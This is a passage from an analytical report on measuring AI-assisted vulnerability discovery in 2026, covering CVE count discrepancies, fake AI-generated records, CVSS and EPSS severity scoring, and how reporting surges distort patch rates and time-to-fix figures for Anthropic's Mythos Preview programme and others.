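VulnCheck's two figures differ by 6,772. At October's average of about 550 records a day, four days would have added only about 2,200. Microsoft's monthly release on 10 November accounts for some of the difference. The earlier figure may also have been a few days old when the article appeared, or the later one may cover more kinds of record. Either way, the two figures don't give a reliable weekly growth rate.

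The gap between the VulnCheck and CVE.ICU totals is less than 3%, but it is larger than the 2,290 records that named an AI as finder in the first ten months of the year. A regulator who took the "before" figure from one source and the "after" figure from the other could produce an apparent effect as large as all the AI-credited records combined.

Monthly figures can differ even more. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's threat intelligence group counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August, a 2.1-fold increase. Google's January figure is 17% higher than that of Lbath and colleagues. Combining Google's August figure with their lower January figure would give a 2.5-fold increase.

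Totals for past years also change. Trend Micro gives 48,185 records for 2025, while CVE.ICU's figure in November 2026 was 48,150. The difference is plausibly due to records that were later rejected. A regular report should use one source throughout, state whether it includes rejected records and which date it uses, and keep a dated copy of the data.

### What else distorts a count

Batched releases can easily make a new model appear to increase the number of published vulnerabilities. Microsoft publishes most of its fixes on the second Tuesday of the month, and Oracle has traditionally published in large quarterly batches. According to *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean* (Jericho, 2026), the Linux kernel team often publishes nothing for days or weeks and then releases many records at once. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, a week before Microsoft's April release and in one of Oracle's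 usual release months. Comparing the two weeks before the announcement with the two weeks after would show an increase even if the model had found nothing. Comparing whole months with the same months of earlier years removes most of this problem.

A ranking of vendors by CVE records partly reflects how much each chooses to publish. The Linux kernel team assigns CVE identifiers generously, on the principle that any bug could be a security bug. Jericho points out that by the team's own policy, some of its records will not be vulnerabilities. Other vendors are more selective. Kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman, posting as gregkh, listed 2,308 records for Linux in the first half of 2026, 1,752 for Google and 843 for Microsoft, and complained that other vendors submit only the ones they feel like submitting.

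Published records have grown partly because the CVE Program now lets more organisations issue them, according to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerability data. Repeating the count with only the issuers that were active before the model's release removes the effect of new issuers, but not the effect of changes within an existing one, such as GitHub's work on its backlog.

Flaws and published records don't always match one to one. On Anthropic's dashboard, three findings in FreeRDP, a program for controlling a computer remotely, correspond to three GitHub advisories and four CVE records, and each advisory covers all three findings. One finding in FreeBSD combined two weaknesses and received two CVE records. Other findings have a GitHub advisory but no CVE record listed. Because a single finding can have both, adding up CVE records and advisories would count many flaws twice. Anthropic's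 total of 733 is calculated this way, by adding 230 CVE records and 503 advisories.

Counts for the same finder can also differ in scope. The dashboard's 230 CVE records cover only flaws that Anthropic handled through its open-source disclosure programme, while VulnCheck's count of 442 is not limited to that programme. Neither figure is wrong, but the difference between them means little.

**Invented flaws.** Some CVE records describe flaws that don't exist. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm JFrog examined 55 CVEs from one GitHub repository and judged 54 to be AI-generated fiction. These included six supposedly critical flaws in SQLite, a widely used database. The fake records still reached the US government's vulnerability database.

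Fifty-four records of invented flaws hardly affect a total of almost 90,000, but they could matter much more in a count of critical flaws in one product. Nobody knows how many other invented flaws are in the list. They also complicate any study of AI's effect, because AI-invented flaws can raise the number of records just as real discoveries do. A regulator can have somebody check every record in a small count, such as the serious flaws in one important program, but a random sample is probably the best available check for the whole list.

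### The flaws outsiders can't count

Public records also leave out flaws that somebody has found but not disclosed. In the first month of Project Glasswing, the programme's roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's report of 22 May. One partner, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs in its systems, 400 of them serious. KIberblick notes that only Anthropic's open-source work can be measured from outside. If Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product and fixes it without disclosing it, the flaw won't appear in public records.

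The figure of 10,000 is uncertain. Anthropic attributes it to the partners in one passage and to both itself and the partners in another. If it includes the 6,202 open-source candidates that the model rated as serious, the partners' share could be as low as about 3,800. Anthropic also doesn't explain how the partners confirmed their findings or whether they removed duplicates.

Far fewer flaws have become public. There are about 470 extra disclosures a month, according to a statistical estimate discussed in a later section. At that rate, 10,000 flaws would take about 21 months to disclose.

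Many of these flaws will probably never get a CVE record. When a company fixes a flaw in a service that only it runs, its customers have nothing to install, so the company may see no reason to request a record. A vendor may also put several flaws into one record. Dangerous flaws that are still waiting to be published may therefore explain part of the difference between 10,000 and 470, but not all of it.

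Anthropic's own backlog is easier to estimate. By 2 November the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, and maintainers had received 1,862 reports from that process. This leaves up to 4,147 confirmed flaws that had not been reported to maintainers, compared with up to 1,259 in May. The real number is lower because some findings are duplicates or flaws that maintainers already knew about, but Anthropic acknowledges that it lacks the capacity to report many confirmed bugs promptly. This group deserves a regulator's attention more than the 28,000 or so candidates that nobody has reviewed or reported, because these flaws are real and the people who could fix them may not know about them.

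### Choosing a count

Whether to count findings, confirmed flaws or published records depends on the question. Most of the misleading headlines of 2026 used a number from one of these stages to answer a question about another.

| Question | Most suitable count | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| How much can the model find? | Candidates from a fixed set of projects and a fixed computing budget | Have people check a random sample |
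| How many real flaws has it found so far? | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Remove duplicates, and state who confirmed them |
| How much work has it given maintainers? | Reports sent | Separate reviewed reports from unreviewed ones |
| How many public flaws must defenders keep track of? | New CVE records | Leave out rejected records |
| Did disclosures rise after a release? | Monthly CVE records from a fixed set of issuers | Compare with the same months of earlier years |
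| How many known flaws are still secret? | Confirmed vulnerabilities not yet disclosed | Separate flaws already fixed from those still open |

No public source shows how many secret flaws the Glasswing partners have. A regulator would have to ask them. Each partner could report a monthly total of confirmed serious flaws that it had neither fixed nor disclosed, without naming the products, so the regulator would learn nothing useful to an attacker.

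## Grading severity

In a count, a flaw that leaks a few bytes of memory has the same weight as one that lets an attacker take over the machine. Most issuers and databases distinguish them using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard that FIRST maintains. Its best-known output is the base score, which runs from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and scores of 9.0 and above are Critical. In reports that AI is finding "serious" flaws, the word usually refers to these two bands.

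### How a flaw gets a 9.8

In version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a scorer answers eight questions to produce a base score. Four are about how easily an attacker can use the flaw: where the attack can come from, whether it depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, what kind of account it requires, and whether another person must first do something, such as open a file. Three are about the loss of confidentiality (secrets leak), integrity (someone alters data) and availability (the system stops working). The last is whether the harm spreads beyond the flawed component. According to FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document*, the base score reflects characteristics of the flaw that stay constant over time, and it assumes a reasonable worst case across the places where people run the software.

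Each answer has a fixed number, and NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* shows how to combine them. Suppose an attacker can reach a flaw over the network (0.85), under any conditions (0.77), without a login (0.85) and without anyone's help (0.85). The attack causes a full loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability (0.56 each), and the harm stays within the flawed component.

- Exploitability: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89
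- Impact: 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³] = 5.87
- Base score: 3.89 + 5.87 = 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8

The formula rounds the score up to the next tenth and caps it at 10. If the harm spreads to other components, a different impact formula applies and the sum is increased by 8%.

Changing one or two answers can move a flaw into another band. All the flaws in this table are reachable over the network, under any conditions and without another person's help:

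| Login needed | Harm | Impact | Exploitability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Full loss of all three | 5.87 | 3.89 | 9.8 (Critical) |
| Basic account | Full loss of all three | 5.87 | 2.84 | 8.8 (High) |
| None | Full loss of confidentiality only | 3.60 | 3.89 | 7.5 (High) |
| None | Limited loss of all three | 3.37 | 3.89 | 7.3 (High) |
| None | Limited loss of confidentiality and integrity | 2.51 | 3.89 | 6.5 (Medium) |

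Scorers can reasonably differ on these answers. For example, if a website lets anyone create an account, one scorer may say that the attack needs a login and another that it doesn't. The first answer gives a rating of High and the second gives Critical.

The same arithmetic probably explains why the NVD scored the Ghost flaw 7.5 and GitHub scored it 9.4. Counting only the database leak gives 7.5. But the leaked data includes the key that controls the site's content, so a scorer could also count a full loss of integrity and a limited loss of availability, which gives 9.4.

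### What version 4.0 changes

Version 4.0 has been available since 2023. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*, scorers now rate harm to the flawed system and harm to other systems separately, instead of deciding whether harm spreads. They also answer a new question about what has to be in place for an attack to work, and they distinguish between a user who, in effect, only has to be present and one who has to take an active step. Scores now come from a lookup table based on experts' rankings of groups of similar flaws, instead of a formula.

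These changes can move a flaw to another band even if every judgement about it stays the same. A flaw that needs no login and causes a limited loss of all three properties scores 7.3 in version 3.1 but 6.9 in version 4.0, so it drops from High to Medium. The 9.8 in the worked example becomes 9.3.

A severity trend can therefore shift when issuers switch versions. When a record has several scores, Epoch AI uses the version 4.0 score, falling back to 3.1 and then 3.0. The rule is sensible, but it means the mix of versions in its data changes over time.

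### How much scorers disagree

Experienced scorers often disagree with each other and with their own earlier ratings. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 196 people who use CVSS and found that they answered some of its questions inconsistently for very common types of flaw. In a follow-up with 59 participants, 68% gave the same flaws different severity ratings than before.

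The score of any single flaw is therefore quite uncertain. This matters less for a total over thousands of flaws, because random errors partly cancel out. It still matters if the errors are systematic, for instance if one organisation tends to score higher than another and starts to score a larger share of the records.

One Ghost score is High and the other is Critical, so choosing between them changes the number of Critical flaws but not the combined share of High and Critical ones. The combined share is probably the safer headline figure, although scorers can also disagree about flaws near 7.0, where High begins.

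### Who assigns the score

The issuer usually provides the first score. The issuer is often the vendor, which knows the code best but may have a reason to play down a flaw. An issuer that sells security research may have a reason to exaggerate one. CISA adds scores to some records that lack one, and until April 2026 the NVD aimed to add its own score to every record.

NIST (2026) ended that policy on 15 April because it could not keep up with submissions. It analysed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were almost a third higher than a year earlier. NIST now prioritises the flaws with the greatest potential for widespread impact, including those in critical software and in CISA's known-exploited catalogue. The others remain in the database without automatic analysis, though anyone can ask NIST by email to look at a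 particular record. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that NIST also moved unanalysed records from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, except those in the known-exploited catalogue.

NIST now chooses which records to score partly by how likely they are to matter, and that alone may raise the share of scored flaws rated High or Critical. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview eight days before the change, so a rise caused by NIST's selection would start at almost the same time as any effect of the model, and researchers could confuse the two.

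NIST also no longer routinely adds a second score if the issuer has already provided one. The Ghost flaw, published in February, has two scores that anyone can compare, but a similar flaw published in May would probably have only GitHub's 9.4. Regulators have therefore lost the easiest way to check whether vendors grade their own flaws fairly.

### What missing scores can do

A severity distribution normally leaves out records without a score, which distorts the result unless those records resemble the rest. In Epoch AI's data for June 2022, 1,200 of 1,973 records had no score that Epoch AI could use, and 54% of the remaining 773 were High or Critical. For 2025 the figure was 44%, with only 6% of records unscored. This difference doesn't establish that flaws became milder, because the 2022 figure describes only the minority of records that already had a usable score.

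Counting none of the unscored records as serious, and then all of them, gives the lowest and highest possible share of serious records. For 2025, Epoch AI's figures give a range of 41% to 47%. For July to October 2026, when 3,309 of 53,931 records had no score, the range is 53% to 59%. The ranges don't overlap, so missing scores can't explain the rise.

Gaps in scoring may be much larger for a single issuer, because some issuers score every record and others score almost none. Lbath and colleagues note that some recent Linux kernel records do not have scores yet, so a severity trend for Linux alone would need much more caution than one for all software.

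### The rise from 46% to 56%

Lbath and colleagues found that the share of scored records rated High or Critical rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026. They used the issuer's score if there was one, otherwise CISA's, and the NVD's if neither was available. Epoch AI's monthly figures give 44% and 57% for the same periods. Its rules don't mention the NVD, which may explain part of the difference.

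A rise like this could occur even if every issuer kept finding the same kinds of flaw. Suppose issuer A rates 30% of its flaws as serious and issuer B rates 60%. If each publishes half of the records, the overall share of serious flaws is 45%. If A then publishes 20% of the records and B 80%, the overall share rises to 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 60% = 54%. This nine-point rise is almost as large as the real one, although neither issuer's flaws have become more serious.

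The real mix of issuers changed a great deal in 2026, with a handful accounting for most of the growth. Lbath and colleagues therefore recalculated the share with every issuer given its 2025 weight:

| Period | High or Critical, with the 2025 mix of issuers |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 38% |
| 2024 | 42% |
| 2025 | 46% |
| July–October 2026 | 57% |

The adjusted rise in 2026 is slightly larger than the unadjusted one, so the changing mix of issuers is not the cause. The rise also appears within individual types of vulnerability. But the share was already increasing by four points a year well before the models of 2026. If that trend had continued, the share would have reached about 50%, so roughly seven of the eleven points are above the trend.

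Even when the set of issuers is held fixed, changes within an issuer could look like an effect of AI on severity. A vendor with too many reports might publish the dangerous flaws first and leave the minor ones for later, which would temporarily raise the share of dangerous flaws among those it publishes. An issuer might also start covering different products.

The monthly figures from Epoch AI suggest some caution about the trend as well:

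| 2026 | High or Critical | Medium or Low | No score | High or Critical as a share of scored records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 2,561 | 2,877 | 211 | 47% |
| June | 4,125 | 3,417 | 273 | 55% |
| August | 7,045 | 4,516 | 691 | 61% |
| October | 8,492 | 7,643 | 866 | 53% |
| November | 7,995 | 7,735 | 1,493 | 51% |

The share of flaws rated serious fell by ten percentage points between August and November, even though their number rose, because issuers published many more Medium and Low flaws. Perhaps vendors had dealt with the worst reports first, or people had started to report smaller problems. Either way, defenders had a greater number of serious flaws to deal with in November, and a regulator who looked only at the share would have missed this.

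Many of the serious flaws are also old. Among flaws whose faulty code Lbath and colleagues could date, High and Critical ones that were at least ten years old appeared 6 to 11 times as often per month in July to October 2026 as in 2025. Most of that increase follows the overall growth in records, but the share of old flaws also rose by six to nine percentage points. Dates are available for most Linux kernel records but only 2 to 3% of the others, so the finding may not apply to software in general. It fits the idea that new tools are finding flaws that earlier reviewers overlooked.

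### Epoch AI's 21 organisations

The 3.5-fold jump that Epoch AI reported after the Mythos announcement covers only 21 organisations with widely used software. They are 17 large vendors, such as Microsoft, Apple and Cisco, and four open-source projects: Linux, Mozilla, Apache and OpenSSL. The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* gives a count of about 1,500 High and Critical records for these organisations in June 2026, the month of the jump.

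All issuers together published 4,125 High and Critical records in June, only 1.4 times the earlier peak of 2,926 in March. Epoch AI reasonably chose the 21 organisations to avoid noisy submissions from less reputable sources. But several of them were also launch partners in Project Glasswing, so a new model would probably affect them earlier and more strongly than the average issuer. The 3.5-fold increase therefore fairly describes these organisations, but not software as a whole.

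The date of the rise is also less clear than the headline implies. Poleg's *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors* counts flaws rated critical or high at a similar group of twenty vendors, using the vendors' own scores. The number was broadly flat in 2022 and 2023, drifted up over the next two years and climbed steeply in 2026. Poleg notes that the climb had begun by February, two months before the announcement. Epoch AI adds that greater interest in looking for bugs may have caused part of the spike.

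In a third count, the security firm Rapid7 found that High and Critical disclosures had doubled in a year to 8,539, according to Cyber Daily's *AI-driven disclosures are collapsing the window for defenders to patch vulnerabilities* (2026). If that figure covers April to June, as the article's date suggests, Epoch AI's total for the same quarter is 16% higher, at 9,933. Both sources show roughly a doubling from the year before. The counts differ more for Critical flaws alone, which rose 21% from the previous quarter in Rapid7's data and 48% in Epoch AI's. This is another reason to prefer the combined share.

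### Are AI-found flaws more serious?

A rising share of High or Critical ratings across all records doesn't show that the flaws AI finds are worse than the ones people find. The evidence on this appears contradictory. Lbath and colleagues compared the 2026 records that name an AI as finder with other records from the same issuers and found that about the same share of each group was rated High or Critical.

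Google's threat intelligence group reached a different result in September. It found that 50% of the flaws it considered likely AI discoveries allow remote code execution, compared with 26% of other flaws (Mascellino, 2026, *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*). Remote code execution lets an attacker run programs on somebody else's machine over a network, and is among the most damaging things a flaw can allow. Google also rated 58% of the likely AI discoveries medium risk and 39% low risk, compared with 28% and 69% of the other flaws.

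These are Google's own ratings, which are much stricter than CVSS scores. Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at Google, told Greig that a high-risk flaw has a notable, direct effect on the target's security and presents attackers with no major obstacle. They can also expect to exploit it reliably, usually on a wide scale. Subtracting the medium and low shares from 100% leaves about 3% for the higher ratings, among both the likely AI finds and the rest. Google's figures suggest that a larger share of AI finds are medium-risk and a smaller share are low-risk, but they don't show a larger share with higher ratings.

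The two studies also use different comparison groups. Google compared the likely AI finds with all other flaws, while Lbath and colleagues compared only flaws from the same issuers. Google says its result largely reflects researchers' choice to point AI agents at critical infrastructure instead of scanning widely. Both results can be correct, because if AI users concentrate on software where most flaws are dangerous, their finds will look more severe than the average flaw but similar to other flaws in the same software.

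Lbath and colleagues found similar severity in the two groups, but most records don't name a finder, so the comparison group probably contains many flaws that an AI found without credit. This would make the groups look more alike than they are. The study is still the better guide to whether a model finds worse flaws than people do in the same software, and so far there is little sign that models do.

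Some maintainers, who see the individual reports, are less impressed. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer tool included in a great many other products. Lbath and colleagues cite him as seeing mostly low and medium flaws, though he described the 2026 reports as high in both volume and quality. In October he announced on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that the project would work on minor vulnerabilities in public, before the release that contains the fix. Doing this with flaws he considered dangerous would be reckless.

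A regulator who relied on outside scores would conclude that curl's flaws had become much more dangerous, but the person who fixes them would disagree. *Curl Haxx Curl*, a page on the vulnerability data site stack.watch, lists 69 flaws for 2026 with an average score of 7.6, compared with nine flaws and an average of 5.8 in 2025. These averages may not include every flaw, and nine flaws are too few for a reliable average. The curl project publishes a severity label instead of a CVSS score, and it labels one of the October flaws, an information leak during certain uploads, "Low".

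Some of this disagreement comes from the scoring system itself, because the base score reflects a reasonable worst case, while a maintainer knows which features people use. AI developers' own ratings also call for caution, since outside reviewers confirmed only 62% of the findings that Mythos Preview had rated as serious.

### What the base score leaves out

A flaw in a blog plugin with 200 users can get the same base score of 9.8 as a flaw in software that runs on half the world's servers. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (CVSS) specification for version 4.0 excludes the number of affected customers and the financial losses from a breach. The base score also doesn't include the likelihood of an attack. Rapid7 (2023) noted in a preview of version 4.0 that the base score measures severity and shouldn't be used alone to assess risk.

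CVSS has optional adjustments for some of this. A scorer can adjust the base score for whether attack code exists, and an organisation can adjust it for its own systems. Version 4.0 has labels showing what a score includes, from CVSS-B for the base score alone to CVSS-BTE for a score with both adjustments. Public databases mostly contain base scores, because the publisher of a record can't know how each organisation has set up its systems.

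The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also runs, estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a published CVE within the next 30 days. Its statistical model is trained on past attacks and uses information such as the type of flaw, the vendor and whether attack code is public. FIRST updates the scores every day, so a flaw's probability can jump when somebody publishes a working attack.

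FIRST compared EPSS with CVSS, using the attacks of October 2023. An organisation that fixed every flaw with a CVSS score of 7.0 or more would have had to fix about 57% of all scored flaws, and attackers used only about 4% of these that month. Flaws with an EPSS probability of at least 10% made up less than 3% of the total, and attackers used about 65% of them. But this smaller group included only 63% of the attacked flaws, while the CVSS group included 82%.

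EPSS is also useful to a regulator because its probabilities can be added up. If 1,000 new flaws each have a probability of 0.2% and ten others each have a probability of 40%, the regulator can expect attackers to exploit about six of them within 30 days, two from the large group and four from the small one. A month with many more records but the same expected number of exploited flaws is less worrying than the count alone suggests.

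EPSS is trained on past attacks, so its scores may be too low if attackers start using AI to exploit flaws they used to ignore. The training data also includes only attacks that somebody detected. And EPSS doesn't measure harm, because an attempt against a small blog counts as much as one against a hospital.

### What to publish with a severity distribution

A regular report should give the number and share of flaws in each severity band, and the number of flaws without a score. For October 2026, Epoch AI's data would give 8,492 High or Critical flaws out of 17,001, with 866 unscored. That is 53% of scored records, and between 50% and 55% of all records whatever the missing scores turn out to be. The report should also state whose scores it used, in what order, and which CVSS versions they follow.

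The report should show both the unadjusted share and the share with the mix of issuers held fixed. It can also summarize the answers behind the scores, such as how many flaws an attacker can reach over the network without a login. These counts are easier to interpret than an average score and more useful to someone deciding what to protect first.

The sum of the flaws' EPSS probabilities would add a rough forecast of attacks. It should use each flaw's score from a fixed number of days after publication, such as seven, because otherwise the scores of older flaws will have had more time to change. For flaws in the most widely used software, the report could also estimate the number of installations, even if only to the nearest power of ten.

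Now that the NVD no longer routinely provides a second severity score, a regulator could pay for one. Two experienced scorers could independently grade a random sample of AI-credited flaws and a similar sample of other flaws from the same issuers, without knowing which group each flaw came from. About 400 flaws in each group would usually be enough to detect a ten-percentage-point difference in the share rated High or Critical. The results would also show how often the scorers disagreed with each other and with the vendors.

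## Measuring patch rates and time to fix

The patch rate is the share of reported vulnerabilities fixed by a stated date, or within a stated number of days of the report. Time to fix is the number of days from the report to the release of the fix. Both are easy to misread when the number of reports is growing quickly. For Anthropic's open-source work, figures published for 2 November 2026 give patch rates from 0.6% to 25%.

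### Three clocks

After a finder reports a flaw, the vendor decides how long a fix takes, and users and system administrators decide how long installation takes. The wait for a public record depends on the vendor, the finder and the record's issuer.

The Ghost flaw had a fix after one day and a CVE record four days later, but attackers were still compromising sites without the fix three months on. The one-day figure measures how quickly the developers responded and is badly misleading as a measure of how long users were exposed.

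The start and end points also affect time to fix. The measure starts with the report, so it leaves out the weeks or months in which a finder holds a confirmed flaw without reporting it. The end point can be ambiguous even within one programme. The glossary for Anthropic's dashboard defines a flaw as patched when a patch has landed, which normally means that the change has entered the project's code, but the dashboard itself describes fixes that maintainers have created and released. Weeks can pass between the two, as when a company that releases fixes once a month holds a finished one for up to four weeks.

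The time it takes for a flaw to get a public record depends as much on disclosure rules as on how quickly anyone works. Anthropic waits 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, so the details of a flaw fixed on day 20 would stay private until about day 65, unless the maintainers published them sooner. Some fixes never get a public record. On 22 May, nine of the 97 patched flaws Anthropic knew of had neither a CVE record nor a GitHub advisory.

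The dates in Anthropic's ledger can't measure this last delay either. In September, Garrity found that Anthropic had updated the ledger only in occasional batches, and that the reveal date shown for a finding was not the day it appeared.

### How a surge lowers the patch rate

Suppose vendors fix flaws in a median of 100 days and, for simplicity, that every open flaw has the same chance of being fixed on any given day. Half are then still open after 100 days and a quarter after 200. If finders send 100 reports every 30 days for 360 days, vendors will have fixed 63% of the reported flaws by the end of that period. Most of the rest were reported recently, and vendors have not had time to fix them.

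Now suppose finders send 1,000 reports in each of the last two months, and vendors work through them at the same pace as before.

| At the end of the year | Steady reports | Surge in the last two months |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 1,200 | 3,000 |
| Flaws fixed | 759 | 1,086 |
| Patch rate | 63% | 36% |
| Median time to fix, fixed flaws only | 61 days | 37 days |
| Share fixed within 90 days of the report | 46% | 46% |

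The patch rate falls from 63% to 36% because two thirds of the reports are now less than 60 days old. Vendors have not slowed down, and they have fixed 327 more flaws than in the steady year.

The median over fixed flaws is wrong in the other direction, because it is too low. The true median is 100 days in both columns, but the median for fixed flaws is 61 days in a steady year and 37 after the surge. A flaw reported a month ago can only enter this calculation if the vendor fixed it within a month, so a surge of new reports adds many quick fixes and no slow ones. Analysts could use this table to conclude, wrongly, either that vendors are failing to cope or that they have become much faster.

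Anthropic published a figure of this kind in May, when it wrote that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks to patch on average. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. The average presumably covers only those 75, so it describes the fastest 14% and gives little idea of how long the other 455 would take.

### Following each month's reports separately

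The simplest remedy is to group reports by the month the vendor received them and give the share fixed within 30, 60 and 90 days. In the example, vendors fix 19% of each month's reports within 30 days, before and during the surge. A drop to 10% for the surge months would be a real slowdown, and a regulator could see it within about a month.

The 90-day figure takes longer because every report in the group has to be at least 90 days old. Survival analysis avoids some of this wait. Medical researchers developed it for trials in which many patients are still alive when the study ends. Here a fix takes the place of a death, and an unfixed flaw counts as open until the last time anyone checked it. The method estimates the share of flaws still open at each age, using only the reports old enough to provide information about that age.

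Take 200 reports, of which 100 are 60 days old and 100 are 30 days old.

1. All 200 have been through their first 30 days. Maintainers fixed 40 of them in that time, so 80% were still open at day 30.
2. Only the older 100 have been through days 31 to 60. Eighty of these were open at day 30, and maintainers fixed 20 of the 80, so 75% of them stayed open.
3. The estimated share still open at day 60 is 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%. Maintainers therefore fix about 40% within 60 days.

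The raw patch rate for the same reports is 60 out of 200, or 30%. Statisticians usually repeat the calculation for every day a fix came out and call the result a Kaplan–Meier curve. The median time to fix, accounting for unfixed flaws, is the point where the curve falls to 50% open. If it hasn't fallen that far, the median is not yet known, and a report should instead give the share fixed by a certain day.

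The method assumes that new reports will be fixed at the same pace as older ones were at the same age. That may stop being true during a surge, so drawing a separate curve for each quarter's reports helps. Rejected reports also need their own category. Counting them as open forever makes vendors look slow, while dropping them from the calculation treats them as if they might still have been fixed. The next section covers why maintainers reject or ignore reports.

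### Anthropic's fixes: 217 or 629?

In November, VulnCheck wrote that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes, which brought the total from 202 to 217. Anthropic's dashboard showed 629 fixes on the same date. The counts differ because Anthropic publishes two series. VulnCheck counted the rows marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, which has a row for each finding. The dashboard gives a running total of reported flaws that maintainers have patched.

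| Source of the count | May–June | August–September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard, "patched upstream" | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Ledger, rows marked "fixed" | 27 | 202 | 217 |

The 97 from May is a dashboard figure, so it doesn't belong at the start of a series with VulnCheck's 202 and 217. Between the last two columns, the number of fixes on the dashboard grew by 208, whereas VulnCheck's figure grew by 15.

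The ledger lags mainly because a flaw that already has a fix apparently stays marked as "disclosed" until its disclosure window closes. That label means only that the maintainer has received the report. But the window can't fully explain the lag. By early September, maintainers had patched 219 flaws that the ledger did not yet mark as fixed. With a 45-day window, most of those rows should have changed by 2 November, but the ledger's count of fixes rose by only 15. In the meantime, Anthropic marked about 1,650 rows as duplicates and withdrew others, which may have removed some that had counted as fixed. VulnCheck also noticed an apparent bug that inflates the number of rows marked "disclosed". The dashboard total is the better count of fixes, although outsiders can check only the part that the ledger has revealed.

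The choice of denominator affects the patch rate even more. VulnCheck compared 217 fixes with 37,966 findings, a rate of 0.6%, but maintainers had received only 5,087 of those findings and could hardly have fixed the rest. Dividing the dashboard's 629 fixes by those 5,087 findings gives a patch rate of 12.4%. Lbath and colleagues split the dashboard's total by how Anthropic had handled the reports. Maintainers had fixed 464 of the 1,871 flaws that an outside firm reviewed first (25%) and 165 of the 3,216 that Anthropic sent directly (5%). The dashboard groups nine reports differently, but the totals match.

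The surge effect is visible in these numbers. The patch rate was 6% in May. It reached 16 to 18% by late summer, based on dividing the dashboard's 421 fixes by Garrity's count of reports, then fell to 12% by November. The total number of fixes had grown by half since late summer, but the number of reports had roughly doubled.

The May figure worried people. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), a blog post of 8 June, called it "weird" that almost none of the flaws had a patch, and suspected a problem with the data. Garrity's list of upcoming deadlines suggests that roughly 1,400 of the 1,596 reports were less than six weeks old on 22 May. If Anthropic had sent reports evenly over six weeks, vendors with a median time to fix of 100 days would have fixed about 13% of the flaws by the end of that period. The actual rate for serious flaws was 14%, which is not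 very strange, though the rate for all reports was only half that.

By November, recency no longer explains the low patch rate for direct reports. Anthropic had sent 1,129 of them by 22 May, and by 2 November maintainers had fixed 165 direct reports, regardless of when they were sent. Even if all 165 fixes were for reports sent by 22 May, at most 15% of those early reports had a fix after 164 days. A median time to fix of 100 days would have produced 68%. Anthropic later removed many direct reports from its count as duplicates, but even if half of the early ones were duplicates, the maximum would be only 29%. Maintainers have therefore left most of these reports without a fix that Anthropic knows of. The same can't be determined for the reviewed reports from the totals, because the 464 fixes could cover almost all of the 467 reports sent by May or be spread over later ones.

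Survival curves would show how quickly flaws are fixed, but outsiders can't draw them from the public ledger, because a flaw that has been fixed but not yet revealed looks the same as an open one. Anthropic could solve this by publishing a monthly table of how many reports it had sent, how many flaws were fixed within 30, 60 and 90 days, and how many reports were rejected or still open. The table wouldn't help attackers, because it would name no projects. It would still undercount fixes. Anthropic says it relies on Claude to find patches that maintainers ship without an advisory, and that it probably misses some.

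### Have vendors slowed down?

The longest record of time to fix comes from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme run by Trend Micro that buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors. It gives vendors 120 days to fix a flaw and publishes the dates of the report and the release. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its 14,738 advisories, spread over the quarters since 2016. The median time to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year, including 2026.

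The median time to fix in the latest quarter is 148 days, the highest in the series and well past the deadline. The data for that quarter cover only six weeks and 28 fixed cases, so the usual 95% confidence interval for the median runs from about the 9th-fastest case to the 20th. The increase is not yet evidence of a slowdown, but it is a reason to check again in the spring.

The finding of no change is also weaker than it sounds, because the medians cover only fixed flaws and the researchers sampled advisories by release date. A flaw that a vendor received in September and has not fixed can't be in the data. Since vendors have up to 120 days, most of the effect of the autumn's record volumes would not appear until winter. The deadline itself may also keep the medians steady, since vendors tend to use most of the 120 days however many reports they have. None of the sampled advisories credits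 an AI, so the series is most useful for checking whether AI-assisted reports are delaying fixes for everybody else's reports.

Google fixes Chrome vulnerabilities faster and seems to be speeding up. It fixed those reported by outsiders in a median of 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. For reports crediting an AI system with the discovery, the median was 16 to 26 days.

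Reports from AI tools may be easier to act on, since a good one includes a working demonstration and sometimes a proposed patch. They may also concern different parts of the browser or more urgent flaws. If these medians leave out open reports, the surge effect also makes the AI group look faster, because credits to AI became common only recently and more of its slow fixes haven't happened yet. In the worked example, that effect alone cut the median from 61 days to 37. A fair comparison would use AI-credited and other reports from the same months, with similar severity, and include the ones still open.

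### Which reports get fixed

Lbath and colleagues also compared the share of reports that vendors and maintainers fix in nine cases, according to how the reports reach the people responsible for the code:

| Programme | Date of figures | Reported | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Built into the owner's workflow** | | | | |
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | 2021 | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| **Curated reports to outsiders** | | | | |
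| Project Zero, reports of 2019–2021 | Feb 2022 | 376 | 351 | 93% |
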